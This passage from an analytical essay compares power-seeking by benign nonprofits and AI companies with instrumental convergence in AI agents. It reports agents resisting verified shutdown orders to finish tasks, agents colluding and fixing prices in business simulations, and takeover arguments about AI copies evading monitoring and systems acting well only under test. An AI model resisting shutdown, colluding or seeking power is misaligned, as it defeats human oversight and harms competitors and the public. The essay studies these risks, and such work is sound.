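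Some agents disobeyed even after confirming that an order was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 postponed a scheduled shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. This is a small real example of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, since an agent that stops can't finish its job. Agents that disobeyed often wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. Many gave no reason, though, and the written reasons may not be the real ones.

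In the main tests, agents disobeyed least when the order said that the team had canceled the task. This also suggests that they disobeyed in order to finish the task, since an agent that valued running for its own sake would have resisted this order too. The pattern didn't hold in tests without the signature check, where agents obeyed most when the order came from a human overseer and least when it said that they had nearly used up their computing budget. Kimi K3 took the low budget as a reason to work faster.

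Biyani and colleagues measured only what agents do after receiving an order, so an agent that talked its operator out of giving the order would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the instructions, and an agent might resist more strongly if it had acquired its goal in training.

### Running a business

Hospitals and universities gather power over decades, so the closest comparison would be an agent that runs an organization for a long time. There don't seem to be any published long-run simulations in which a model runs a charity. Researchers have mostly simulated businesses, where the agent's assigned goal is to make money. Because money is the final goal, a large bank balance is not evidence of instrumental convergence, but the agent's methods of making money can be.

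Agents often fail to accumulate money because they are bad at it. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents told to maximize their cash over 50 simulated days all finished with less than they started with. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents kept a company going to the end of the simulation in only 16% of trials, while human experts always did. Newer models do better, but in *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), only the best of seven consistently beat a simple set of rules at running an equipment rental business for 200 days. An agent that loses money may be seeking it as much as one that makes it, so these failures aren't much evidence against power-seeking.

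Agents running real shops have spent and discounted too freely. The Decoder reports that Anthropic put an AI manager in charge of Claudius, the agent that ran its shop, to correct its naive pricing. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and giveaways by half. Futurism describes an AI that started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering, among other things, a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

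A simulated town produced something more like hoarding. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. Money stopped circulating, and the distribution of wealth barely changed over the first two weeks, though it shifted somewhat more later. Money would also stop circulating if the agents never thought of going shopping, so the result doesn't show that they were determined to save. Replacing the underlying model changed every measured outcome, so other models might well have spent more.

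The most successful agents have begun to seek market power. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark created by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, and Claude Opus 5 later reached $11,182, according to TechFeed.

In another version, several agents compete on the same street and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices after learning that they would be competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, soon undercut it, and finished first with about $7,400.

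Claude Fable 5 went further in Andon Labs' tests. According to NeuronFeed, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. A gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

The agent's goal here was money, and control over a competitor was a means to it, as instrumental convergence predicts. A hospital gets similar control by buying its only rival. But Fable 5 may have treated the simulation as a game, just as people who would never fix prices at work will try to bankrupt their friends in Monopoly.

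An agent can also pursue one convergent means without pursuing another. Fable 5 formed cartels in most of its simulations but disobeyed at most 0.3% of the stop orders it could verify.

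## What the cases share and what explains it

Organizations, like AI agents, pursue some convergent means and neglect others. Nearly all the organizations examined so far gathered money, but they differed in what else they sought and in whether they ever stopped. The table below applies the five questions to each group, with a dash where the question doesn't apply or there is little evidence.

| Organizations | What power did they gather? | Did they differ from profit-seekers? | What did they do after a loss? | Did they stop when more no longer helped? | Did they stop when the goal was met? |
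|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit hospitals | Money, market power | Somewhat | Cut some services that lose money, rebuilt savings slowly | Slowly; many kept unneeded beds | — |
| Universities | Money, prestige | — | Cut staff; some may have protected the endowment | Elite ones added few places | — |
| Foundations with no closing date | Money, a long life | — | Took more investment risk when interest rates fell | Large ones mostly pay out near the legal minimum | — |
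| Foundations with a closing date | Money, for a limited time | — | — | Yes, by design | — |
| Charities with a goal they could finish | Donors, volunteers, experience | — | Townsend's leaders sold vitamins | — | Freedom to Marry closed; the polio foundation took up birth defects |
| OpenAI | Money, staff, a leading position in AI | Less and less | Turned to investors when donations fell short | No sign of it yet | Its mission no longer has an end point |
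| Anthropic | Money, influence over rivals, control by its founders | Somewhat | — | Short delays only | — |

Money or donors appear in every row, so the cause can't lie only in running hospitals. Bostrom would predict roughly this pattern, but the cases are a weak test of his prediction because an organization that never raises money rarely lasts long enough for anyone to study it.

The dashes are a reason for caution about the rest. Only hospitals have many for-profit counterparts doing the same work in the same towns, so they are the only case where we can say with any confidence how much difference a benign mission makes. The difference seems moderate. Nonprofit hospitals raise prices when they can, perhaps by less than for-profits do, and they protected their patients better in a crisis.

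### Which kinds of power

Influence was less common than money, or at least harder to see. Hospitals with few competitors used their influence to raise prices, and both AI companies have sought influence over governments. The evidence on foundations and universities is mostly about money, which researchers can look up in tax returns, so we shouldn't conclude that these institutions have little influence.

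Many organizations became entrenched without having to try. State approval rules protect nonprofit hospitals from takeover, and a foundation lasts forever unless somebody decides otherwise. The clearest deliberate attempt to entrench control is the special voting share that keeps Anthropic's founders in charge.

Of the convergent means Bostrom lists, organizations were worst at protecting their original goals. The polio foundation replaced its goal. OpenAI gave up its independence from investors, and later its caps on profit, to raise money. Berlan recorded many substantive changes to other nonprofits' missions. An ideal agent would not give up its goal to get money, because the money could then no longer serve that goal. Organizations probably do so because the people who hold the original goal leave and the organization keeps its money.

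Accumulation helped the mission most clearly when an organization held cash and spent it in an emergency, as nonprofit hospitals did in 2008. It did the most harm when it left the people the mission was meant to serve with fewer options. Patients in Santa Cruz lost the option of a second hospital, and universities turned away good applicants they could have afforded to teach. Unspent wealth is harder to judge, since a foundation that saves may be waiting for a better opportunity.

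### Leaders' interests and the iron law

An organization whose leaders want power for themselves may gather it whatever its mission says. Robert Michels, who studied European socialist parties before the First World War, is the best-known source for this explanation. He chose a hard test, because these parties existed to spread equality and democracy. Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book on political parties, argues that a few leaders came to control them anyway:

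1. Workers are weak individually, so they need an organization.
2. Thousands of members can't decide everything in meetings, so they appoint delegates.
3. The work gets more complicated, and the delegates become paid experts in law, finance and parliamentary procedure.
4. Members can no longer check what the experts do, and would struggle to replace them.
5. The leaders begin to treat their positions as their own property and use the party's rules and appointments to keep challengers out.

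He summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," and it became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

Personal ambition matters mainly at the last step. Michels thought that oligarchy came partly from changes in leaders' psychology but "still more" from practical necessity, so even a party of sincere people would become an oligarchy. His theory is therefore closer to instrumental convergence than it is reputed to be. Socialists built an organization because it would help them win socialism. They then came to believe that the organization contained the revolution within itself, and that it was better to give up democracy than to weaken the organization.

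Michels thought that leaders get their power mainly from being indispensable. In 1864 Ferdinand Lassalle, the president of a German workers' association, threatened to resign unless its members protected him from criticism, and they expelled his critic. Similarly, OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep the staff without him.

However, the iron law describes who controls an organization and explains little about how much power the organization has over anyone else. A party controlled by three people can still lose every election. Most hospitals, universities and foundations also have no mass membership that could vote out the trustees, so a small group controls them from the start, much as small groups came to control the parties Michels studied.

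In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied a large exception to the iron law, the International Typographical Union. Two parties competed for office in this North American printers' union. Lipset (1988) recalls that their basic sample was only 434 men in New York. They sampled printing shops and then people within them to compare men with similar backgrounds in different workplaces. Lipset concluded that the union's existence proved the iron law was "not made of iron."

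*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) lists the original book's main explanations. Printers were skilled and educated, local branches ran their own affairs, and members spent time together outside work. Union officials also earned little more than the members did, so an official who lost an election could go back to printing without losing much income. The head of a large hospital system or university usually has more to lose.

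It is hard to know how far to generalize from the printers. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* notes that the book credits a combination of causes and cannot estimate precisely how much each contributed. The exception may not have lasted. A later study by Stratton, which Levi and colleagues cite, found that this union too had drifted toward oligarchy by the 1980s.

Levi and colleagues describe another exception, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers on the American West Coast. It has stayed democratic even though shipping containers transformed the work and reduced its membership. Its members were not highly educated and it had no permanent opposition party, so union democracy seems to require neither. Levi and colleagues give much of the credit to the union's hiring hall, which shared out work fairly and brought members together every day to talk politics.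 Oligarchy therefore looks like a strong tendency that some organizations can resist for decades, though leaders rarely lose elections in most of the unions researchers have studied.

The best evidence that leaders' interests play a role in benign-mission organizations comes from comparisons in which the mission stayed the same but the leaders' situation changed. Some university presidents protected an endowment most when it was close to the value they had inherited. Foundations paid out less once the last living donor had died. Neither change would make sense if the mission alone guided decisions.

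Other leaders acted against their apparent interests. The trustees of the Rosenwald Fund closed it nine years early, and the Gates Foundation is cutting its staff. Hospital chief executives earn more when their hospitals make more money, but the merger studies don't test whether this is why hospitals buy their rivals. Leaders' interests probably explain a good part of the saving at universities and foundations, and an unknown part of hospitals' growth.

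### Growth by luck

Famous organizations are a biased sample, because people notice the ones that grew. To see how much this could matter, imagine 1,000 organizations of equal size. Each year, every one of them has an even chance of growing by 20% or shrinking by 20%, whatever its managers do. After 30 years we would expect the following:

| Good years out of 30 | Size compared with the start | Organizations with at least this many good years |
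|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.54 | 572 |
| 17 | 1.2 | 292 |
| 19 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 22 | 9.3 | 8 |

A good year and a bad year together leave an organization at 96% of its former size (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). The median organization has 15 of each, so it ends at 54% of its starting size (0.96¹⁵). About 708 of the 1,000 finish smaller than they began, but about 8 grow more than ninefold. Anyone who studied only those 8 would see that each expanded in at least 22 of the 30 years, and could probably find a strategic plan to explain each expansion, even though none of the organizations sought anything.

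Real nonprofits are much more unequal than those in the example, where the largest 5% hold about 29% of the total. *Virginia's Nonprofit Sector* reports that in 2010 the largest 4% of nonprofits in that state, those with revenues of at least $50 million, did 83% of the spending. The 68% with revenues below $1 million did 1% of it. If all organizations started equal, yearly swings of 20% would take roughly 180 years to produce that much inequality. But a hospital needs operating rooms and a youth club needs only a hall, so organizations start at different sizes, and much of the gap reflects the kind of work they do.

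The gap has also been widening. Spending in Virginia became more concentrated between 2005 and 2010, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Nonprofits Capture Increasing Share of Charitable Dollar* (2015) describes the same trend in American donations. Random growth also widens the gap, because lucky organizations keep pulling away from unlucky ones, so the trend doesn't show that big charities are using their power to get bigger.

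A better test is whether large charities grow at a faster rate than small ones, as they should if they use their size to grow further. Under Gibrat's law, an organization's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Backus (2012), in *Gibrat's Law and Legacy for Non-Profit Organisations*, followed 56,218 charities in England and Wales from 1998 and found that the law generally held once he allowed for closures. An earlier American study that he cites found that small charities grew faster, so neither finding suggests that having power helps a charity gain more.

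Gibrat's law doesn't show that growth is pure luck, though, because a thousand equally ambitious charities would produce the same pattern as a thousand indifferent ones. Backus also left out schools, churches and the trusts that run public hospitals, so we can learn little from his results about the kinds of organization where we have seen the most accumulation.

### Few closures

American nonprofits rarely close. Using an unusually long set of records, Harrison and Oxley (2025) found in *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth* that 1% to 2% exit each year, while the number of new ones equals 4% or 5% of the total. At an exit rate of 1.5% a year, half of today's nonprofits would still exist in about 46 years. The charities Backus studied failed at a similar rate, about 1.7% a year.

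Other estimates of nonprofit failure vary more. *How many nonprofits will shut their doors?* (Harold, 2020) modeled the finances of 315,698 American charities and estimated that about 4% would run out of money within three years even without a crisis. New nonprofits may be much more likely to fail. *The End is Nigh* (Lecy and Van Holm, 2015) found that 5.3% of those founded in 1992 failed within three years, compared with 24.3% of those founded in 2007. The 2007 group went through a recession, which may explain much of the difference.

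Records of nonprofit closures are poor. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vital Records* (2014) explains that before a 2006 law, the IRS had no power to remove organizations that stopped filing returns, and that it began removing them only in 2011. Before then, many nonprofits that appeared active had already closed, and one that the IRS listed as closed was still operating. Closure rates may also be rising. Clerkin and Nguyen (2026) write in *Early warning system* that closures and layoffs are happening faster than the data can capture.

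Closures are concentrated among tiny organizations. Of the closures that Nonprofit Quarterly counted between 2004 and 2014, 89% were of organizations with less than $25,000 in assets or too little revenue to have to report any. When very large nonprofits disappeared from the records, they had usually merged, split or changed their legal form. In Britain, 94 of the 100 largest charities on one year's list were still there the next year, according to the Financial Times' *The rise of the mega-charity that may never die* (2017). That is only about nine more than in the random example, where about 85 of the largest 100 would keep their places.

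Low closure rates don't show that nonprofits are determined to survive. The owners of a failing business can close it and keep whatever is left, but a charity's trustees have to pass the remaining assets on to other charitable work. Harrison and Laincz, in *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector*, built a model in which this constraint, along with goals other than profit, keeps nonprofits open when a business would close. The model fits their finding that American charities closed very rarely between 1989 and 2003.

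The growth of the whole sector is even weaker evidence about any one organization. The IRS reports that the number of American nonprofits more than doubled between 1975 and 1995. If openings exceed closings by 3% of the total each year, the number doubles in about 23 years even if no nonprofit grows. *The Nonprofit Sector in Brief* reports that from 1994 to 2004 the American economy grew by less than 37% after inflation, while nonprofits' total assets grew by about 90%. Some of that growth in assets must be accumulation, but stock prices also rose over the decade, and Americans spent more on health care, which nonprofits often provide.

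### Survival without ambition

Closures can also make nonprofits look more cautious than they are. Suppose 500 charities keep large reserves and 500 keep none, and 1% of the first group and 3% of the second close each year. After 30 years, about 370 charities with reserves and 200 without would remain, so the share with reserves would have risen from 50% to 65% even though no charity had changed its behavior.

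In Thorstad's terms, this requires only Goal Realization. Reserves help charities with many kinds of missions survive, so over time most surviving charities have reserves, whether or not anyone pursued them. An observer could easily mistake this for Goal Pursuit.

The risk is greatest for single famous cases such as UPMC and OpenAI, which people study because they became large, and smaller for studies that compare many organizations before and after the same event. Luck can't easily explain why universities cut their payouts after bad years but didn't raise them after good ones, or why prices rose more at Santa Cruz's hospitals than at similar hospitals elsewhere. Those findings have other weaknesses, but they don't depend on selecting organizations that became large.

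### Competition

Competition might force organizations to grow even if their leaders would rather not. Foundations are the best test of this because they have almost no competitors. Large ones accumulate anyway, so competition can't be the whole explanation. The hospital in Santa Cruz also raised its prices just after it bought the only other hospital in the city, when any pressure to keep up should have eased.

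Elite universities have a better excuse for not growing, since a university that expands alone may lose prestige to its rivals. But Yale enrolled about 200 more students in 2017 and still rejected more than nine in ten applicants. The pressure to protect their prestige is probably real, but weaker than the universities' caution about expanding implies.

An AI company's attitude to regulation is better evidence of why it is growing than its spending is, because a company racing only to keep up should welcome rules that slow everyone. Anthropic has asked for such rules, while OpenAI's president has helped fund a committee that favors light regulation. Competition therefore explains Anthropic's growth more convincingly than OpenAI's. A law that slowed every developer would be a much better test, because we could see which companies used the extra time to make their models safer and which looked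 for ways around the law.

### Law and donors

The law and donors' conditions don't fully explain accumulation, because organizations under the same rules often behave differently. Atlantic Philanthropies spent everything under much the same tax law that lets other foundations last forever. A foundation's payout rate also falls when its last living donor dies, even though the law stays the same. Donors' conditions left universities free to spend about a third of the average endowment in 1985, but the universities had chosen to save it.

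The law does explain some things well. Many large foundations pay out about 5%, most likely because Congress chose that number. State oversight helps protect nonprofit hospitals from takeover, and the ban on dividends may leave them with spare cash that their managers never sought. The law seems to have more effect on how entrenched organizations are, and on the minimum they must spend, than on what they do with their remaining freedom.

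These explanations don't easily account for organizations that treated power as a means, and so used it or gave it up. Nonprofit hospitals spent their cash on doctors, nurses and equipment. Foundations spent more after disasters in their home states, and Freedom to Marry closed after it won. These cases are the best support for instrumental convergence, though less dramatic than the hoarding people usually cite.

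### What limited accumulation

An overseer who wants to spend the money can limit accumulation. The evidence from donors' deaths is fairly strong, but the effect on payout rates is small. The evidence that churches restrain the hospitals they oversee is weaker.

Closing dates seem to work when the people in charge believe in them. The Rosenwald Fund and Atlantic both kept to theirs, and federal agencies designed to be temporary were more likely to close than others. But founders who choose a closing date already care less about permanence, and there is little evidence on how an unwilling foundation would respond to an imposed one.

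Organizations also give up power more easily when their people and donors have other options. Freedom to Marry's staff and supporters had them, but the leaders of the Townsend movement had few. The printers' union also fits, since its officials could return to ordinary work on similar pay. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways.

A shortage of money limits accumulation more reliably, and the evidence for this from hospitals with growing numbers of uninsured patients is fairly good. But these hospitals aren't choosing to hold back, and patients may suffer first. After the 2008 crash, hospitals with larger losses cut services such as emergency psychiatric care. Payout rules limit growth less, since a foundation with good investments can obey them and keep growing.

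Organizations keep some voluntary promises and break others, which may depend on whether they still need other people's money. Rosenwald's trustees kept their promise when they already had all the money they needed, and Freedom to Marry kept its promise when it had nothing left to raise money for. OpenAI gave up its caps on profit while it was trying to attract investors. With so few cases this is only a guess, but if it is right, Anthropic's promises will be hardest to keep over the next few years, while it is still raising the money to meet $895 billion in commitments.

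## How far the evidence carries over to AI

People will decide whether Anthropic keeps its promises, so in one respect the company is a more familiar kind of agent than its models. The evidence from hospitals and foundations may not apply to those models at all. The main reason to think it might apply is that instrumental convergence should follow from having goals, whatever the agent is made of, and several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically.

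### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents that move among a finite number of states, receive a reward in each, and always follow the best plan for collecting rewards. A goal here is a list of how much reward each state gives. Their results about shutdown concern agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, so only where the agent ends up matters.

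Suppose that such an agent can let somebody switch it off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently into making either tea or coffee. Its goal gives rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and we don't know which gets which. There are six possibilities:

| Reward for being off | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
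| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals. The other two give the highest reward to being off. Swapping the rewards for being off and for tea turns each of these two into a goal that favors staying on, because tea then has the highest reward. The remaining two goals rank coffee highest, so they also favor staying on. The same swap works for any other set of rewards, so at least as many arrangements favor staying on as favor switching off. If the agent had nine things to do while on, 90% of the arrangements would favor staying on, which is the threshold Arbital suggests for calling something convergent.

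Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from that state, averaged over many goals. In the example, an agent that is off gets an average of 2, while one that is still on can pick the better drink and gets an average of 2.67. They also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, turning left kills the player. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it better to avoid that turn, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

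Even in this theory, gaining power isn't always the best plan. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one move leads to a place with access to three outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first place gives more power, but going there is best for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour. A hospital that buys its neighbor when a referral agreement would do is taking a similar detour.

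The theorems apply to agents that find the best possible plan, and real AI systems rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that many cruder ways of making decisions also tend to produce power-seeking, provided that designers can aim them at different outcomes by changing their settings. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead the agent to seek it.

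### What counting leaves out

Thorstad thinks these results do little to show that AI will try to disempower humanity. He points out that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on shuffled versions of it. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make him a criminal, but he didn't get his values by shuffling, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. We could use the theorems to predict what an AI system will do only if its developers could easily have given it one of the shuffled goals by mistake.

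He also describes a problem he calls Dreamland, in which eight harmless states, such as counting sheep in eight different ways, replace the off state. An agent can move freely among these states but never leave them. It has eight possible outcomes in Dreamland and two outside it, so 80% of arrangements favor going to Dreamland. If the counting argument is sound, we could make most AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that the eight states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

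Even an agent that avoids shutdown needn't want to rule anyone. It could seek power in this sense to save whales. Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad (2024) complains that the theorems assume agents that are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumors so that it can test drugs faster. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, already an old model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence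 that AI systems understand what people mean by their instructions, but weaker evidence that they will act on this understanding. In the experiments on office jobs, most of the agents that took an improper shortcut had opened the relevant rules first.

The best reply to the shuffling objection is that the shuffling represents our ignorance of which goal a system has. Developers don't pick goals at random, but they can't yet check exactly which goal a system has learned, so it is reasonable to ask what most of the possible goals would lead to. Tarsney argues along these lines, and says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He leaves open whether the goals of real systems will be anything like random ones.

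This reply is only as strong as the claim of ignorance, and we know quite a lot about what developers are aiming for and something about how often they miss. The reply to Dreamland has a similar weakness. A defender can say that we should count only outcomes an agent might plausibly care about. That is surely right, but the conclusion then depends mostly on our beliefs about the agent's goals and very little on the theorem.

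Organizations are useful evidence here because their goals, like an AI's, are not assigned at random. The founders of a hospital or a foundation choose a mission they think is good. These cases therefore show what agents do when somebody has tried to give them a good goal, a situation the theorems don't address. Most of these organizations still accumulated money, but some behaved like the agent in the first two rows of the table, including Freedom to Marry, which preferred to close once it had won.

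### Two kinds of power that can't be ranked

Tarsney asks a more general question than Turner and colleagues. Instead of assuming that agents collect rewards as they go, he assumes only that an agent has preferences about outcomes and chooses whatever gives the best result on average. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

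If one situation lets an agent do everything it could do in another and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation improves an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, every agent that wants anything will choose it, even at a small risk of something bad. Survival, information and money all come close to fitting this description, though money fits less well than the others.

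Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and then there may be no answer. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes and that an agent has to choose between two kinds of power. With a veto, it can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, while each of the others has a chance of 1/6. These are its chances of getting an outcome it likes:

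| Agent | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes three of the four outcomes) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (likes only one) | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please agent should take the veto and the other should take the boost. If we don't know which agent we have, we can't say which option it will probably choose, so neither option counts as more power in a way that would predict its behavior. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that power can't rank every pair of options.

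Organizations seem to differ in this way too. A hospital that mostly wants to avoid disaster has reason to hold cash to protect itself from bankruptcy. OpenAI has been pursuing one goal it considers very valuable, so it has reason to spend what it raises on computing and accept more risk. Both are gathering resources, but we couldn't have predicted which would save its money just from knowing that they want power.

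### When nearly everything is within reach

The difficulty disappears for an agent that could have complete control. Someone who can bring about any outcome with certainty has both the veto and the boost, and can achieve any goal at least as well as someone in any other position. Tarsney shows that nearly complete control is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to AI systems with a good chance of such control than to AI systems in a world like today's. In today's world, even the most powerful people can't hope for such control, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want, such as a quiet life.

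The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains how the chance of success affects an agent's decision about whether to seize power. The agent has to weigh how satisfied it is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

Suppose an agent values carrying on as usual at 80, success at 100, and failure at 0. It minds the lying and stealing involved, which takes 10 off the value of success, leaving 90. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth 90p, so it should try only if p is above about 89%. If it minded three times as much, it would never try, because even certain success would be worth only 70.

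Now suppose that success is certain and that the agent has so many ways to succeed that it can find one it doesn't mind. Trying is then worth 100, and the agent should do it even if carrying on as usual is worth 99. Carlsmith concludes that if taking over the world were this easy, the agent would need only a slight reason to want it. If it isn't that easy, showing that power would be useful is far from enough to show that the agent will seek it. Carlsmith's argument is probably the best answer to Thorstad's point about the bank he wouldn't rob, but it depends on how large an advantage AI systems will have over everyone else. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system could take over by itself if AI improved very quickly. He also stresses that slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help stop it.

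No hospital or university has ever had the chance to take control of a country. The closest cases are organizations that could easily gain a little more power, such as large foundations that pay out only the legal minimum, or the hospital in Santa Cruz that could buy its neighbor without notifying regulators first. These cases suggest that a good mission doesn't reliably stop an agent from taking power when it is easy to get. We can't infer from them how the same trustees would have behaved if they could have taken control of the country.

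Organizations test instrumental convergence where it should be weakest, because they can never have very much power. If hospitals and foundations still accumulate power because it helps their missions, we should expect a stronger tendency in an AI system that could have nearly all of it. We shouldn't expect this if they accumulate power because of managers' interests or tax law.

### The same argument about corporations

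Other people have compared AI with organizations, usually with corporations. Stuart Russell does so in his book *Human Compatible*. The law professor Joel Bakan, writing about business rather than AI, likened corporations to psychopaths. Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, uses the comparison to criticize the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. She summarizes that argument in three steps:

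1. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. They have goals that differ from ours, can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and seek power. The argument would seem to imply that they will destroy us, but they cause problems that people can more or less control. Someone might answer that corporations are made of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then include these differences, because its conclusion depends on them.

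Grace also questions whether taking over the world is a sensible way to achieve most goals. For example, she would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help a little, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI system trying to increase Amazon's market share might sell people far too much without murder ever being its best strategy. She still considers human extinction from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

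Her comparison doesn't show that AI is safe, because the differences she lists may be real. Some of her readers thought these differences were decisive. One replied that employees' interests conflict more as a company grows, that staff can stop the company from doing anything too objectionable, and that a large conspiracy among them would leak. Another stressed that AI systems could think much faster than people, copy themselves and share what they know almost instantly.

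Her argument is still a useful check on this one. Benign organizations seem to offer a warning about AI, since even agents with good missions gather power. But they also seem to offer some reassurance, because organizations have gathered power for centuries without people permanently losing control of them. Anyone who accepts the warning has to explain why the reassurance doesn't also apply to AI. They can do so only if AI would seek power for similar reasons but wouldn't be restrained in the same ways.

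### The differences, one at a time

The most obvious difference is that organizations are made of people, whose own aims and scruples limit what the organization can do. OpenAI's board couldn't remove Sam Altman against the wishes of the staff, and managers who wanted to do something terrible would need a lot of help. An AI system may need nobody's help, so any restraint has to come from its own goals or from outside.

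But people also seem to cause much of the accumulation, as when a university president guards an inherited endowment. An AI system running a foundation has no career to protect and might spend the money more readily than a human trustee would. Replacing people with AI therefore removes both a cause of accumulation and a limit on it, which probably makes AI agents less likely than people to gather power for petty reasons, but harder to stop if they have a serious reason.

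Organizations are also less consistent because they contain many people, and a hospital may never follow one plan for long. Carlsmith lists this consistency among the things an AI system needs before it can seek power dangerously, and thinks developers are already aiming for it because they want systems that can finish long projects. If they succeed, AI agents will be closer than hospitals to the ideal planners in the theorems. The evidence from organizations would then understate how strongly AI agents pursue useful means.

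Law and rivals hold organizations back too. Regulators can block a merger, and an insurer can take its customers elsewhere. Carlsmith separates efforts to shape what an agent wants from efforts to limit what it can do, and observes that ordinary life depends on both. A charity's mission is meant to shape what it wants, while the attorney general limits what it can do. Developers can also limit AI systems by monitoring them and restricting their access, but limits that work on current systems may not work on much more capable ones. The good behavior of organizations may therefore make AI look safer than it is.

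The law also helps organizations accumulate power. It lets them own property, sue and exist indefinitely, and it makes some of them hard to take over. Grace notes that AI systems, by contrast, don't hold property and usually don't earn wages, so most of the value of their work goes to their owners. Unless that changes, an honest AI system will find it much harder than a hospital to accumulate wealth, and one that wants power will have to get it through people or by breaking rules.

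Speed is another difference between organizations and AI. Pennsylvania's attorney general had years to respond to UPMC, because hospitals take a long time to build and contracts take a long time to expire. Turner mentions that AI might reason step by step a million times faster than the brain. An agent with even a small fraction of that advantage could gain a lot of power before anyone noticed. Speed also affects whether power is worth acquiring. Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for extra computers that would take an hour to steal. If it could steal them in a few seconds, it would have a reason to. AI agents therefore lack most of what makes organizations slow to gather power, although agents that work only on short tasks also lack the decades that make an endowment attractive.

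Organizations can't copy themselves. A hospital chain that wants another hospital has to find a building and hundreds of staff, who won't all share its aims. An AI system can run many copies of itself if it has enough computers, which probably makes extra computers more valuable to it than extra beds are to a hospital. Copies may also cooperate more easily than colleagues. Carlsmith expects that copies will often want the same things in the long run, though not if each wants power only for itself, and he notes that monitoring might make it hard for them to communicate. If one copy has a dangerous goal, the others probably have it too, whereas a bad president at one university is little evidence that other universities have bad presidents. But an agent with many copies has less reason to care whether any one of them survives.

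An organization's founders write down a mission, which later trustees interpret, but AI systems get their goals from training. Developers reward a system for good results and hope it learns the goal they intended. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained systems generally do not pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may together produce a goal that nobody chose.

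One of Thorstad's examples looks much like goal displacement. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A university that protects its endowment while turning away students it could teach may be doing something similar. Turner imagines the same thing happening with power. If staying alive and gathering resources help a system succeed often enough in training, it could come to want them for their own sake.

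Thorstad thinks that such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Developers can also test a system thousands of times and retrain it, which founders cannot do with a board of trustees. But a system might behave well in a test only because it suspects it is being tested. Of the differences between AI agents and organizations, the effect of training is the hardest to judge, because it could make the agents either more or less faithful to a good goal than organizations are.

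The differences between organizations and AI weaken the reassuring evidence more than the warning that benign missions can lead to accumulating power. Organizations have been kept in check mostly by constraints outside their missions. They are slow, they depend on people, and others can block them. A sufficiently capable AI system might escape all three constraints. But the warning is also weaker than it first looked, because much of what made organizations accumulate power, including ambitious managers and a favorable tax code, doesn't apply to AI.

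### One's own results or everyone's

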